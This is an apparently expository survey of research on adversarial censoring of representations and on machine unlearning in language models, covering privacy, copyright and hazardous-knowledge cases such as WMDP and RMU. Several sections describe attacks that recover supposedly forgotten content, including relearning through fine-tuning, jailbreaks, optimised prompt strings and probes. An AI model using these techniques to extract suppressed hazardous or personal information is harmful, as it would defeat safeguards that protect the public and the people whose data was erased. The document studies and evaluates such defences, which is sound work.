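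The Places365 scene results come closest to a success. Information-theoretic censoring left recovery at 2.29 percent, while task accuracy fell only from 91.41 to 89.82 percent. Chance, at 1.37 percent, may be too strict a baseline. A kitchen is always indoors, so a representation that held only the answer "indoors" would still rule out every outdoor scene. If all scenes are equally common, knowing whether a scene is indoors or outdoors doubles the chance of guessing it, to 2.74 percent. Since the model's answer was right about 90 percent of the time, the task alone would account for recovery of about 2.5 percent. On the plain test, the censored model therefore revealed no more about the scene than the task required, and de-censoring raised recovery only slightly above that level. A stronger test might find more, but Song and Shmatikov's summary, that censoring cannot suppress such information,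 is too sweeping for this case.

The same method did badly elsewhere. Identity was still recoverable at many times the chance rate, whereas knowing someone's gender could at most double that rate. In a task of recognising people in photo albums, accuracy fell from 77.34 to 29.64 percent, yet the sensitive attribute (whether two faces came from the same photograph) was still recoverable 82.02 percent of the time, against 68.50 percent by chance.

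Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tested them on faces of four races. A fresh classifier recovered race from the representations with 60.81 to 61.99 percent accuracy, nearly as well as from a model trained on all four. The features that distinguish men's faces from women's evidently also help to distinguish races, even when the training data include only one race. An adversary cannot censor an attribute that does not vary in its training data. A model trained on one race is also a poor baseline for judging removal, because it reveals almost as much about race as a model trained on all four.

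The other experiment assumed access to the weights. Developers had normally censored only the last layer, so Song and Shmatikov built new identity classifiers on the earlier layers of a model censored in this way and trained them further on a small set of labelled faces. The classifier built on the third layer was 7.42 points more accurate than a model trained from scratch on the same faces. Censoring the earlier layers blocked this reuse, but at the strongest setting, censoring the first or third layer lowered the model's accuracy on its original task by about 45 points.

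### Why a fresh classifier succeeds

Unlike the fresh classifier, the adversary has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing to defeat its current rule. Suppose a representation has one coordinate, positive for one group and negative for the other, and the adversary has learned that positive means the first group. The encoder can defeat it by swapping the signs. The adversary then learns the reverse rule, the encoder swaps back, and over time the adversary's accuracy averages about 50 percent. A fresh classifier trained on the frozen encoder will still separate the groups perfectly.

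*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) identifies the same weakness in real training. Adversarial training usually doesn't find the best balance between encoder and adversary, because it can stall at many other points. In an artificial problem with a known perfect solution, adversarial training from 100 random starts rarely produced a representation that hid the attribute. This kind of failure best explains the tweet results, where the fresh classifier had the same architecture as the adversary.

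A second weakness is that representations are trained against only one family of adversaries. Balunović and colleagues tested the method MaxEnt-ARL on a standard dataset of census records. Adversaries of the kind used in training predicted the attribute with 50.00 percent accuracy, but simple preprocessing of the representation raised accuracy to 85.18 percent. With another method, LAFTR, a larger network raised accuracy from 72.05 to 84.58 percent. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) finds a similar weakness in the linear projections used on word embeddings. Representations that are safe from a simple linear classifier can still reveal the attribute to one that chooses among several classes.

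In both cases, the adversary's score is only a lower limit on what someone could recover. To get an upper limit, Balunović and colleagues built reversible encoders. With an estimate of how the original data are distributed in each group, they can calculate how likely any representation is to come from either group. The best possible adversary always picks the more likely group, and its accuracy is at most (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the distance between the two groups' distributions of representations, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the census data, the calculated limit was 61.12 percent, and the strongest adversary they trained reached 59.56 percent. Task accuracy was 84.43 percent, compared with about 86 percent for the adversarial methods. The guarantee depends on the estimate of the original distributions, which is easier to make for a table with a few columns than for photographs or text. The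 encoder also needs each person's group as an input.

Some early evaluations missed the gap because of how they tested. Elazar and Goldberg point to work on private text representations that reported only the adversary's own score. An earlier paper on the same kind of censoring that Song and Shmatikov studied had tested with logistic regression, a linear classifier weaker than the adversary it was meant to check. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage. Other researchers used adversarial training to help models work across languages or subject areas. They had no particular need to know whether the discarded information was recoverable, and did not test for it.

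### Whether a partial reduction is worth having

One defense of censoring is that reducing leakage is useful even if some remains. The tweet results partly support this. When the task was to detect mentions, censoring reduced the recovery of race from 21.5 to 13.1 points above chance without lowering task accuracy. For gender, it reduced recovery only from 10.1 to 8.5 points above chance, and task accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

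In fairness research, a recovery score can be converted into a measure of possible unequal treatment. If two groups are equal in size, a classifier that identifies the group with accuracy *a* gives a positive answer more often for one group than for the other, by a margin of 2*a* − 1. A decision program that happened to use the same rule would favour one group by the same margin. In the emoji task, the margin was 29 points before censoring and 12 afterwards, or 19 on the unseen tweets. This is an improvement, but a developer relying on the adversary's 49.0 percent accuracy would have expected a margin close to zero. A better classifier might also find a rule that separates the groups by more than 19 points.

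The privacy risk from a weak leak depends on how much text an observer can collect. A guess from one tweet that is right 56 percent of the time reveals little about its author. If errors on different tweets were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by one author would be right about 89 percent of the time. The true figure is probably lower because errors on one person's tweets tend to coincide, but small leaks can still add up. *Privacy-aware Early Detection of COVID-19 through Adversarial Training* (2022) accepts from the start that a representation is unlikely to be fully protected, and seeks protection that keeps the main task reasonably accurate.

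Partial censoring is easiest to justify when nobody is trying to recover the suppressed information. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the age of mice from gene activity, with an adversary to suppress irrelevant differences such as those between datasets. Logistic regression still recovered a considerable amount of the suppressed information, though usually less as they gave the adversary more weight. The size of the model's errors also varied less between datasets, as intended. They caution that the benefit was uneven and that too much censoring can discard useful signal. They describe the effect as partial suppression and say there is no theoretical reason to expect complete removal, particularly when the attribute is correlated with what the model has to predict.

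## Personal and copyrighted data after machine unlearning

Partial suppression is unlikely to satisfy someone with a legal right to have their data erased, though it may be good enough for a model that estimates the age of mice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, that right applies when an organisation no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. *SoK* also cites Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Publishers have also gone to court, including The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles. But *SoK* found no commercial product in 2025 that explicitly offered unlearning, so the evidence comes almost entirely from research benchmarks.

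### The retrained model as the standard

A request to delete particular training data has a precise standard of success, called exact unlearning. Yoon and colleagues define it as a procedure that produces models with the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on all the training data except the forget set, the examples to be deleted. The definition compares distributions because training starts from random weights and takes examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models.

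Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one record. Write *P*ᵤ(*S*) for the probability that unlearning produces a model in some set *S*, and *P*ᵣ(*S*) for the probability that retraining does. For every *S*, two conditions must hold:

- *P*ᵤ(*S*) ≤ *e*^ε *P*ᵣ(*S*) + δ
- *P*ᵣ(*S*) ≤ *e*^ε *P*ᵤ(*S*) + δ

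If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome that has a 10 percent chance after retraining must have roughly a 9 to 11 percent chance after unlearning.

A model that meets this standard may still output the removed information, as with the telephone number that it could infer from other documents. Even exact unlearning may not stop a model from reproducing a passage from a novel, because reviews and fan sites also quote it.

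### Exact unlearning by retraining a part

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation needed for retraining by limiting how much of a system each record can affect. In their method, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. Within a shard, the developer adds the data to training one slice at a time, saving the weights before each new slice.

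Suppose there are 1,000 records in five shards of 200, and each shard has four slices of 50. Each shard has its own model, which trains on the first slice, then on the first two, then on the first three, then on all four. With one pass per stage, a model processes 50 + 100 + 150 + 200 = 500 records, counting repeats, and the five models together process 2,500. If someone whose record is in the third slice of the second shard asks for erasure, the developer reloads the weights that the second model had before its third stage and repeats the last two stages without the record. Those stages process 149 + 199 = 348 records, about 14 percent of the original total. Neither the other four models nor the saved weights were trained on the record, so the result is what the same procedure would have produced without it.

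Sharding saves less retraining as requests accumulate. If ten requests are handled together and each is equally likely to fall in any of the five shards, they affect about 4.5 shards on average. Each model also learns from only a fifth of the data, which can reduce accuracy. For a large language model, the developer would have to train and run several such models, so researchers mostly use approximate methods.

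### Gradient ascent and its relatives

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set, by minimising the average of log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the loss has no natural stopping point and long runs can ruin the model. Developers often add a second term that either trains on a retain set in the normal way (called gradient difference) or penalises departures from the original model's predictions on that set.

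Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes gradient ascent slow down. Let *r* be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. For one example, the loss simplifies to

(2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start *r* is 1, and the push against the answer is exactly as strong as in gradient ascent. With β set to 1, the push is only 2 percent as strong by the time *r* has fallen to 0.01.

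These losses make the answers in the forget set improbable, but they are computed without reference to a retrained model. Researchers have to test separately whether the result resembles a model that never saw the data.

### Relearning time and membership tests

Researchers knew that unlearning could leave data hidden in a network before anyone applied these methods to chatbots. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) studied image classifiers and warned that someone could still extract data from a network's weights even if its outputs didn't reveal it. Their goal was that no test of the weights should distinguish the altered network from one trained without the data. One of their checks was relearning time, the number of rounds of further training a network needs to regain its earlier performance on the forgotten images. This number is informative only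 when compared with the relearning time of a network retrained without those images.

Privacy researchers more often used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* that the usual attacks were too weak. These attacks apply the same rule to every example, although some examples are easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on them. Attacks tailored to each example were significantly stronger against both image and language models. They showed that some unlearning methods protected certain people's examples but made others in the data to be forgotten easier to identify. Unlearning could also make the remaining training data less private.

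*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a membership score can mislead. The score, a common one, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely words in a text. In the original model, a text from the forget set scored higher than one from the retain set 70.8 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean the score was useless to an attacker. After aggressive gradient ascent, the figure fell to 26.1 percent. This could be mistaken for better protection, but an attacker could reverse the rule and be right 73.9 percent of the time, more often than before unlearning. Further training then raised the figure to 74.5 percent, although the model's accuracy on the forgotten texts had recovered only from zero to 2.1 percent. The changes in the score reflected distorted probabilities rather than how much of the text the model could reproduce.

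### The Harry Potter model

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) made the best-known claim of successfully unlearning copyrighted text. It reported that about one hour of fine-tuning on a single GPU had effectively erased the ability of Meta's language model Llama 2 to generate or recall Harry Potter content, with almost no effect on its performance on common benchmarks.

Since they could not retrain the model, they tried to estimate what a model that had never seen the books would predict. First, they trained a copy further on the books. Words that the copy favoured more strongly than the original did were likely to be specific to the series. If *v* is the original model's score for a word and *v′* is the copy's score, the estimated generic score is

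*v* − α max(0, *v′* − *v*)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that "Ron" scores 8 in the original and 10 in the copy after a sentence about Harry's best friend. With α at 5, its generic score is −2, and an ordinary first name wins. Eldan and Russinovich also replaced names and invented terms in the books with generic ones, and used the model's own predictions on the altered text. They then fine-tuned the original model to give these generic continuations.

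*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the released model. The unlearning held up well on Eldan and Russinovich's measure of familiarity with the books. But the model did about as well as the original on question-and-answer tests about Harry Potter, and probes detected a comparable amount of knowledge in its representations. Lynch and colleagues also tried rephrased and translated prompts, jailbreaks, and further training on the first three books.

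Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, object to the relearning test. A model retrained on the first three books can learn from them who Harry's friends are, so a correct answer afterwards does not show that the information had survived unlearning. A convincing relearning test therefore has to leave the answers out of the new training data. The objection does not affect the question-and-answer or probing results, which required no further training of the model.

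### Relearning without the answers

Hu and colleagues built their experiments around that requirement. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and applied gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten of them. For each author, they picked one book, removed every pair that mentioned it, and retrained the model on some of the remaining pairs. When the original unlearning had been brief, the model then named the missing book in more than 70 percent of tests. Longer unlearning made the titles harder to recover, and the success rate fell again after about 40 steps of retraining.

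A similar experiment on Harry Potter recovered the name "Hermione Granger" using excerpts that left out every sentence containing either word. This is weaker evidence of failed data deletion, because the name was presumably in Llama 2's pre-training data as well as in the text that Hu and colleagues added. A model retrained with only the added text removed would probably produce her name too. The invented authors avoid this problem because they could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data.

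The most relevant copyright test used an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. Hu and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama 2 to memorise the excerpt, applied unlearning, then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters, which GPT-4 had written and which contained no text from the excerpt. They gave the model the first halves of fifteen 80-word passages and measured how closely its continuations matched the originals. After this relearning, the continuations matched significantly more closely, especially for models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, and some were verbatim. Fifteen passages from one book is a small sample, but general facts about the characters could hardly have taught the model the novel's exact wording. On a benchmark of weapons-related questions, where a language model graded answers from 1 to 10, relearning on public articles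 raised the average score from 1.27 to 6.2.

Hu and colleagues tested why related text might work by training a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. They unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed. With seven repetitions of the pair in the original data, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in 8 percent of tests after 7 steps of relearning, 48 percent after 12 and 100 percent after 17. With one repetition, it never did. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of each word given those before it, but evidently can leave the association between two words intact, so that "Mark" follows once "Anthony" becomes probable again.

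This attack requires fine-tuning the model, which some companies offer as a paid service even for models whose weights they keep private. Other attacks need only prompts. *SoK* describes an experiment in which a model that had unlearned the TOFU answers gave them correctly when it received only part of the question, and another in which optimised strings of extra text recovered 54 percent of the forgotten knowledge. It also describes an attack that directly optimises the vectors a model receives as input. This attack can make a model produce text it has never seen, so its success does not show whether the forgotten knowledge survived.

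Hu and colleagues also found that their attack could restore answers to multiple-choice questions, but not written completions, against a method that scrambles representations at one chosen layer. The attack worked much better when they knew which layer the developer had altered.

### Neurons that mask an answer

Work published in 2025 and 2026 investigated what unlearning changes inside a model. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes. If its value is *h* and the probability of the correct answer is *P*, its contribution is

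*A* = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*

The derivative ∂*P*/∂*h* is the rate at which the probability changes as *h* increases. Neurons with positive *A* support the answer, and neurons with negative *A* oppose it.

An unlearning method can suppress an answer by weakening the positive contributions to it or by strengthening the negative ones. Suppose one neuron contributes +3 to an answer. Training another to contribute −3 has roughly the same effect on the output as deleting the first, until later training disturbs the second. Yang and colleagues found that most methods strengthened the negative contributions more than they weakened the positive ones. Their own method, SSIUU, penalises any change in the negative contributions during unlearning, so training has to weaken the positive ones instead.

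They tested it on a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. After unlearning, they retrained the model on a tenth of the forget set and scored it on the rest. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about real celebrities, and the share of the correct wording that the model reproduced when asked about TOFU's invented authors.

| Method | Celebrities, after unlearning | Celebrities, after retraining | Authors, after unlearning | Authors, after retraining |
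|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 68.42% | 19.49% | 48.72% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 48.13% | 19.32% | 45.41% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0% | 31.58% | 19.57% | 87.39% |
| SSIUU | 0% | 14.81% | 17.75% | 31.82% |

The celebrity questions had three options, so guessing would score about 33 percent. The zeros arise because the team excluded questions that the unlearned models still got right by chance. The score for gradient ascent is therefore clear evidence of recovery, but the 31.58 percent for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, could be guesswork. That low score would have been misleading on its own, because almost all of the wording about the invented authors came back with the same method. When the team retrained Llama on 1,000 unrelated instruction-following examples, no method scored above 33.33 percent on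 the celebrity questions, so this experiment is not good evidence that harmless fine-tuning restores the answers. With Qwen 2.5, however, gradient ascent reached 63.64 percent.

SSIUU resisted retraining best in both columns, but its score on the authors still rose by 14 points. Some of that rise may have come from the model learning how the answers are usually phrased. The comparison did not include a model that had never seen the authors, so it cannot separate that learning from recovered memory.

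Evidence from representations also points to masking. *SoK* describes an experiment that compared TOFU questions a model had unlearned, questions it had kept, and similar questions it had never seen. After unlearning, the representations of the kept and unseen questions remained close together, but those of the unlearned questions formed a separate cluster. A retrained model should have placed the unlearned questions with the unseen ones. When researchers combined an ordinary question with an unlearned one, the model did worse on the ordinary question. It had apparently learned to treat the unlearned questions as a signal to answer badly, which requires it to recognise them.

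### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

To study when forgetting can be undone, Xu and colleagues classified unlearning by whether further training restores performance on the forget set and whether performance on the retain set gets worse. The ideal is irreversible forgetting with no loss of performance on the retain set.

Researchers trained the language model Yi-6B to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests, using gradient ascent at different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). They then briefly retrained it on all the forgotten data. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9 percent on the data to be forgotten (the forget set) and 65.5 percent on the data to be kept (the retain set).

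| Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The recovery of the forget set is hard to interpret because the relearning data were the forget set itself, so Hu and colleagues' objection to retraining on the answers applies. The retain-set results are better evidence. At the middle learning rate, accuracy on the retain set rose from 6.2 to 65.0 percent, almost its original level, even though the relearning used none of that data. Brief training on other texts could not have taught the model that much, so most of its ability must have survived the apparent collapse. At the highest learning rate, that ability was lost and the model was no longer useful.

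Jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and rounding the weights to lower precision all failed to restore performance after the reversible collapses. Only further training restored it, so a tester without permission to train the model would have concluded that the content was gone.

Xu and colleagues could sometimes predict the outcome without relearning. They measured how far unlearning had shifted each layer's activity and averaged the shifts. On forget-set inputs, the average was about 12 at the middle learning rate and about 133 at the highest. Such measures could serve as a warning, though the thresholds depend on the method and the task.

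The ideal outcome did not occur in the main experiments, where relearning on just a tenth of the forget set restored performance. It seemed to occur in one extra experiment, in which Xu and colleagues made 50 unlearning requests using gradient difference combined with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 37.8 percent, and relearning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9 percent. In a more aggressive run, accuracy fell to 27.8 percent, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5 percent. The researchers later saw the same pattern in two other models.

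They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the "seemingly" is important because these relearning runs were a mild attack. The runs used no forget-set data, while a tenth of that set had been enough to undo other methods. Unlearning also lowered accuracy on the retain set, by 9.6 points in the first run and 14.1 in the second, and relearning recovered only a small part of that loss.

### Sentence structure and topic

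Hu and colleagues found that relearning works better when the new text is related to the forgotten text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues proposed that shared sentence structure matters more than shared topic.

Yoon and colleagues began with flaws in BLUR, a benchmark that had identified topic as the main factor in recovery. BLUR compared highly related, loosely related and unrelated texts by training the model for one pass through each set, but the sets differed in size, so some gave the model more updates than others. It also measured recovery only at the end, although recovery often peaked earlier. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the highest score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as descriptions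 of the characters. That result may overstate how much knowledge returned, because the score counts words shared with the original model's answers, and a model that only recovers its fluency will share more of them.

A second experiment, on TOFU, required the exact answer. The team unlearned ten invented authors from a Llama 2 chat model, then tested questions that asked for an author's full name, such as one born in Kuwait City on a given date. One relearning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. To measure similarity of form, they counted the fewest single-character edits *d* needed to turn one sentence into another:

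similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer sentence)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set about different authors and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

With all three unlearning methods, training on questions about different authors restored the forgotten names more effectively than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored nothing, even after many updates, while questions about different authors restored names after a few. Only the questions about the same authors contained the missing names, so the names must have survived unlearning, and the model had apparently lost its tendency to give a name in reply to that form of question. Hu and colleagues' results with lists of first names had hinted at the same thing. Relearning on women's names, which shared the format but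 did not include the target pair, succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for gibberish.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that forget sets are too uniform. If every question about a name has the same wording, unlearning can succeed by suppressing that wording. They propose paraphrasing each question in several ways before unlearning, and report that this makes relearning less effective and does less damage to the rest of the model.

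### Information in hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose probes recovered the year of Elton John's stag party, published their analysis in September 2026. Their theorem puts numbers on the gap between what a representation contains and what an output reveals. Let *S* be the sensitive content, *R* the final representation, *C* the prompt and any words generated so far, and *Z* the next word. *I* is mutual information, as in the censoring experiments. Along a single direction in the representation, the average position μ depends on *S*, and random noise with variance τ² is added to it. If the noise has a normal distribution and is independent of the prompt and the content, then

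- *I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*(μ)/τ²)
- *I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

*N*(μ) measures how widely μ spreads as the content varies, and ε measures how much the last layer responds to movement in that direction. This ε is unrelated to the one in the definition of approximate unlearning. If *N*(μ)/τ² is 15, the representation holds at least 2 bits of information about *S*, enough to identify one of four equally likely answers. If Var(μ) is 16 and ε is 0.01, the next word reveals at most about 0.002 bits.

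After relearning on news articles, a model trained with Reisizadeh and colleagues' method reproduced 61 percent less verbatim text than one unlearned with the earlier method designed to resist such training. The improvement was only 19 percent for knowledge of the articles' contents, so exact wording may be easier to remove than facts.

### Whether suppression is enough

*SoK* replies that a developer may not need removal. Suppression can be a legitimate stated aim if the model no longer reproduces the targeted content under the conditions in which people will use the model. It may even be preferable, because it does less harm to the model's other abilities.

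In their June 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that much of this work should not be called unlearning. They would reserve the term for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a specified set of data. They would classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, and the Harry Potter method as knowledge editing because it overwrites answers. *SoK* lists gradient ascent among the methods intended for removal because it classifies methods by their designers' aim, while Yoon and colleagues look at what the training objective can guarantee.

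Loose terminology has affected how unlearning is tested. TOFU's original measure compares how strongly the unlearned model and a retrained one prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, and applies a statistical test to the difference. Several later papers used TOFU's questions without the retrained model and counted any failure to give the answer as success. The MUSE benchmark compares unlearned models with a retrained one when testing for privacy leaks, but not when testing for memorised text or facts.

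A model's failure to answer questions from the removed data is an especially poor test of unlearning when that data taught a general skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. The model could refuse every question from that dataset and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. A model retrained without the dataset would lack that improvement, so a properly unlearned model should lack it too.

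One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues answer that researchers can use a substitute, such as a copy saved before the model was trained on the disputed data, or claim only that the model no longer discloses the content. They would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each is supported by the right kind of evidence.

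New names would not change any of the results, but they would help readers decide which ones count as failures. Eldan and Russinovich claimed to have erased a model's ability to recall the Harry Potter books, so its normal scores on questions about them count against that claim. A company that promises only that its chatbot will not recite a novel makes a narrower claim, which Hu and colleagues' experiments do not refute as long as outsiders cannot fine-tune the model. People who ask for their personal data to be erased from an open-weight model do not have that protection, because anyone can fine-tune it.

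## Hazardous knowledge after machine unlearning

A model that refuses to discuss biological weapons may still have learned a good deal about them, and a well-chosen prompt can get past the refusal. This is why AI safety researchers took up unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, so that even a jailbroken model could not provide it. They had in mind companies that keep their weights private, which could apply unlearning just before deploying a model, even if a customer had already fine-tuned it.

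### WMDP and RMU

Li and colleagues needed to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any, so they built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Specialists wrote its 3,668 four-option questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions test knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as research that leads up to it or a single component of a cyberweapon. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, one of the models tested, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the sensitive ones.

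The same paper introduced an unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It fine-tunes a model on hazardous text, drawn from scientific papers and code repositories, and on harmless text from Wikipedia. Write *M*(*t*) for the representation that the altered model computes for a token *t* at one chosen layer, and *M*₀(*t*) for the original model's representation of the same token. RMU minimises the sum of two averages:

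- over hazardous text, ‖*M*(*t*) − *cu*‖²
- over Wikipedia text, α‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖²

Here *u* is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and *c* and α are settings the developer chooses. The first term drives the representation of every hazardous token toward the same meaningless point, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The second term keeps the representations of other text where they were. The team found it enough to change the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

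The paper tests RMU on three open-weight models, using the biology and cybersecurity questions to measure hazardous knowledge and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to measure general knowledge. Guessing would score 25 percent on each test. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
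| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

Three earlier methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. The best of them on biology left accuracy at 43.8 percent and lowered MMLU accuracy by seven points. RMU lowered the MMLU average only slightly, but it caused large losses in introductory virology and computer security.

The WMDP scores may be too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions. A model that knew no virology could still pick up on patterns like that. Scores between 30.7 and 34.0 percent suggest that RMU disrupts how a model processes such questions as well as what it knows about them.

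### The evidence in the original paper

Li and colleagues recognised that a model could score low and still contain the knowledge, so they trained linear probes on every layer of the unlearned models, using half of the questions, and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". They also ran an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

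Li and colleagues were more cautious elsewhere in the paper, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. In an appendix, they reported that fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts restored its performance on the cybersecurity questions. They considered this outside their threat model, since a company that keeps its weights private controls what happens after unlearning, and they said that RMU did not solve the problem for open-weight models. In its announcement of the work, *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety wrote without such caution that an early version of the method "removes hazardous knowledge".

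The appendix experiment did not settle whether the knowledge had survived. The fine-tuning texts covered the same subjects as the questions, so the model could have relearned some of the answers. Relearning tests in privacy research have the same ambiguity.

### Removal as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid mistaking suppression for removal. Their definition of removal can be illustrated with the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Suppose there were another history in which it was founded in 1949 and every document gave that year. In each history, a developer trains a model on the documents and then makes it unlearn the year. The two models' weights will differ because training is partly random. But if the unlearning method removes the year, nobody can tell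 from the weights which history they came from.

In symbols, let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and *U* the unlearning procedure. Removal requires

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is again mutual information. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit. Someone who could read the right year from the weights 90 percent of the time would show that they hold at least 0.53 bits:

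1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53

The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge. A model that had never seen the founding date of the World Health Organization could still rule out a date a million years ago if it knew what the organization is. The definition also doesn't require the model to stay useful. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy it, so a fair test has to limit how much general ability the method destroys.

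### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The definition can't be tested directly, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an experiment. They collect facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They make the model unlearn all of them, then split them at random into a set *T* of 628 and a set *V* of 157. They retrain the model on *T*, with the correct answers, and test it on *V*.

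Retraining on *T* cannot teach the answers in *V*. It can, however, reverse a general tendency to get such questions wrong. If accuracy on *V* rises well above the level of guessing, the answers must have been in the weights all along. The score is

recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining on *T*) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after retraining on *T*)

Both models get the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format applies to both. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score divided by the original's, and it includes points that guessing would earn. If the original model scores 60 percent and the unlearned one 53, the recovery rate is 88 percent, but guessing among the four options would already give a rate of 42 percent. Counting only points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, the unlearned model recovered 28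 of the original's 35, or 80 percent.

The main experiments tested three unlearning methods on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3: gradient difference, RMU, and training on sentences that stated each wrong answer as fact. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5 percent of its original value. They used ordinary prose to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, since a method that works for only one format has not removed the fact.

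Three of their datasets tested facts that the model had learned in pre-training: one covered the years of twentieth-century events, and the others used questions from MMLU and WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they filtered the 3,260 in biology and cybersecurity to 785 that seemed independent. The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three datasets and all three methods. Retraining also restored most of the accuracy lost in the unlearned version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released.

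The 5 percent limit might have kept the methods from working at full strength, so Deeb and Roger relaxed it. They applied RMU so strongly to the facts about years that accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25 percent, yet retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten facts. Gradient ascent with no protection for other knowledge also often failed to prevent recovery. The methods could apparently damage much of a model without removing the targeted facts.

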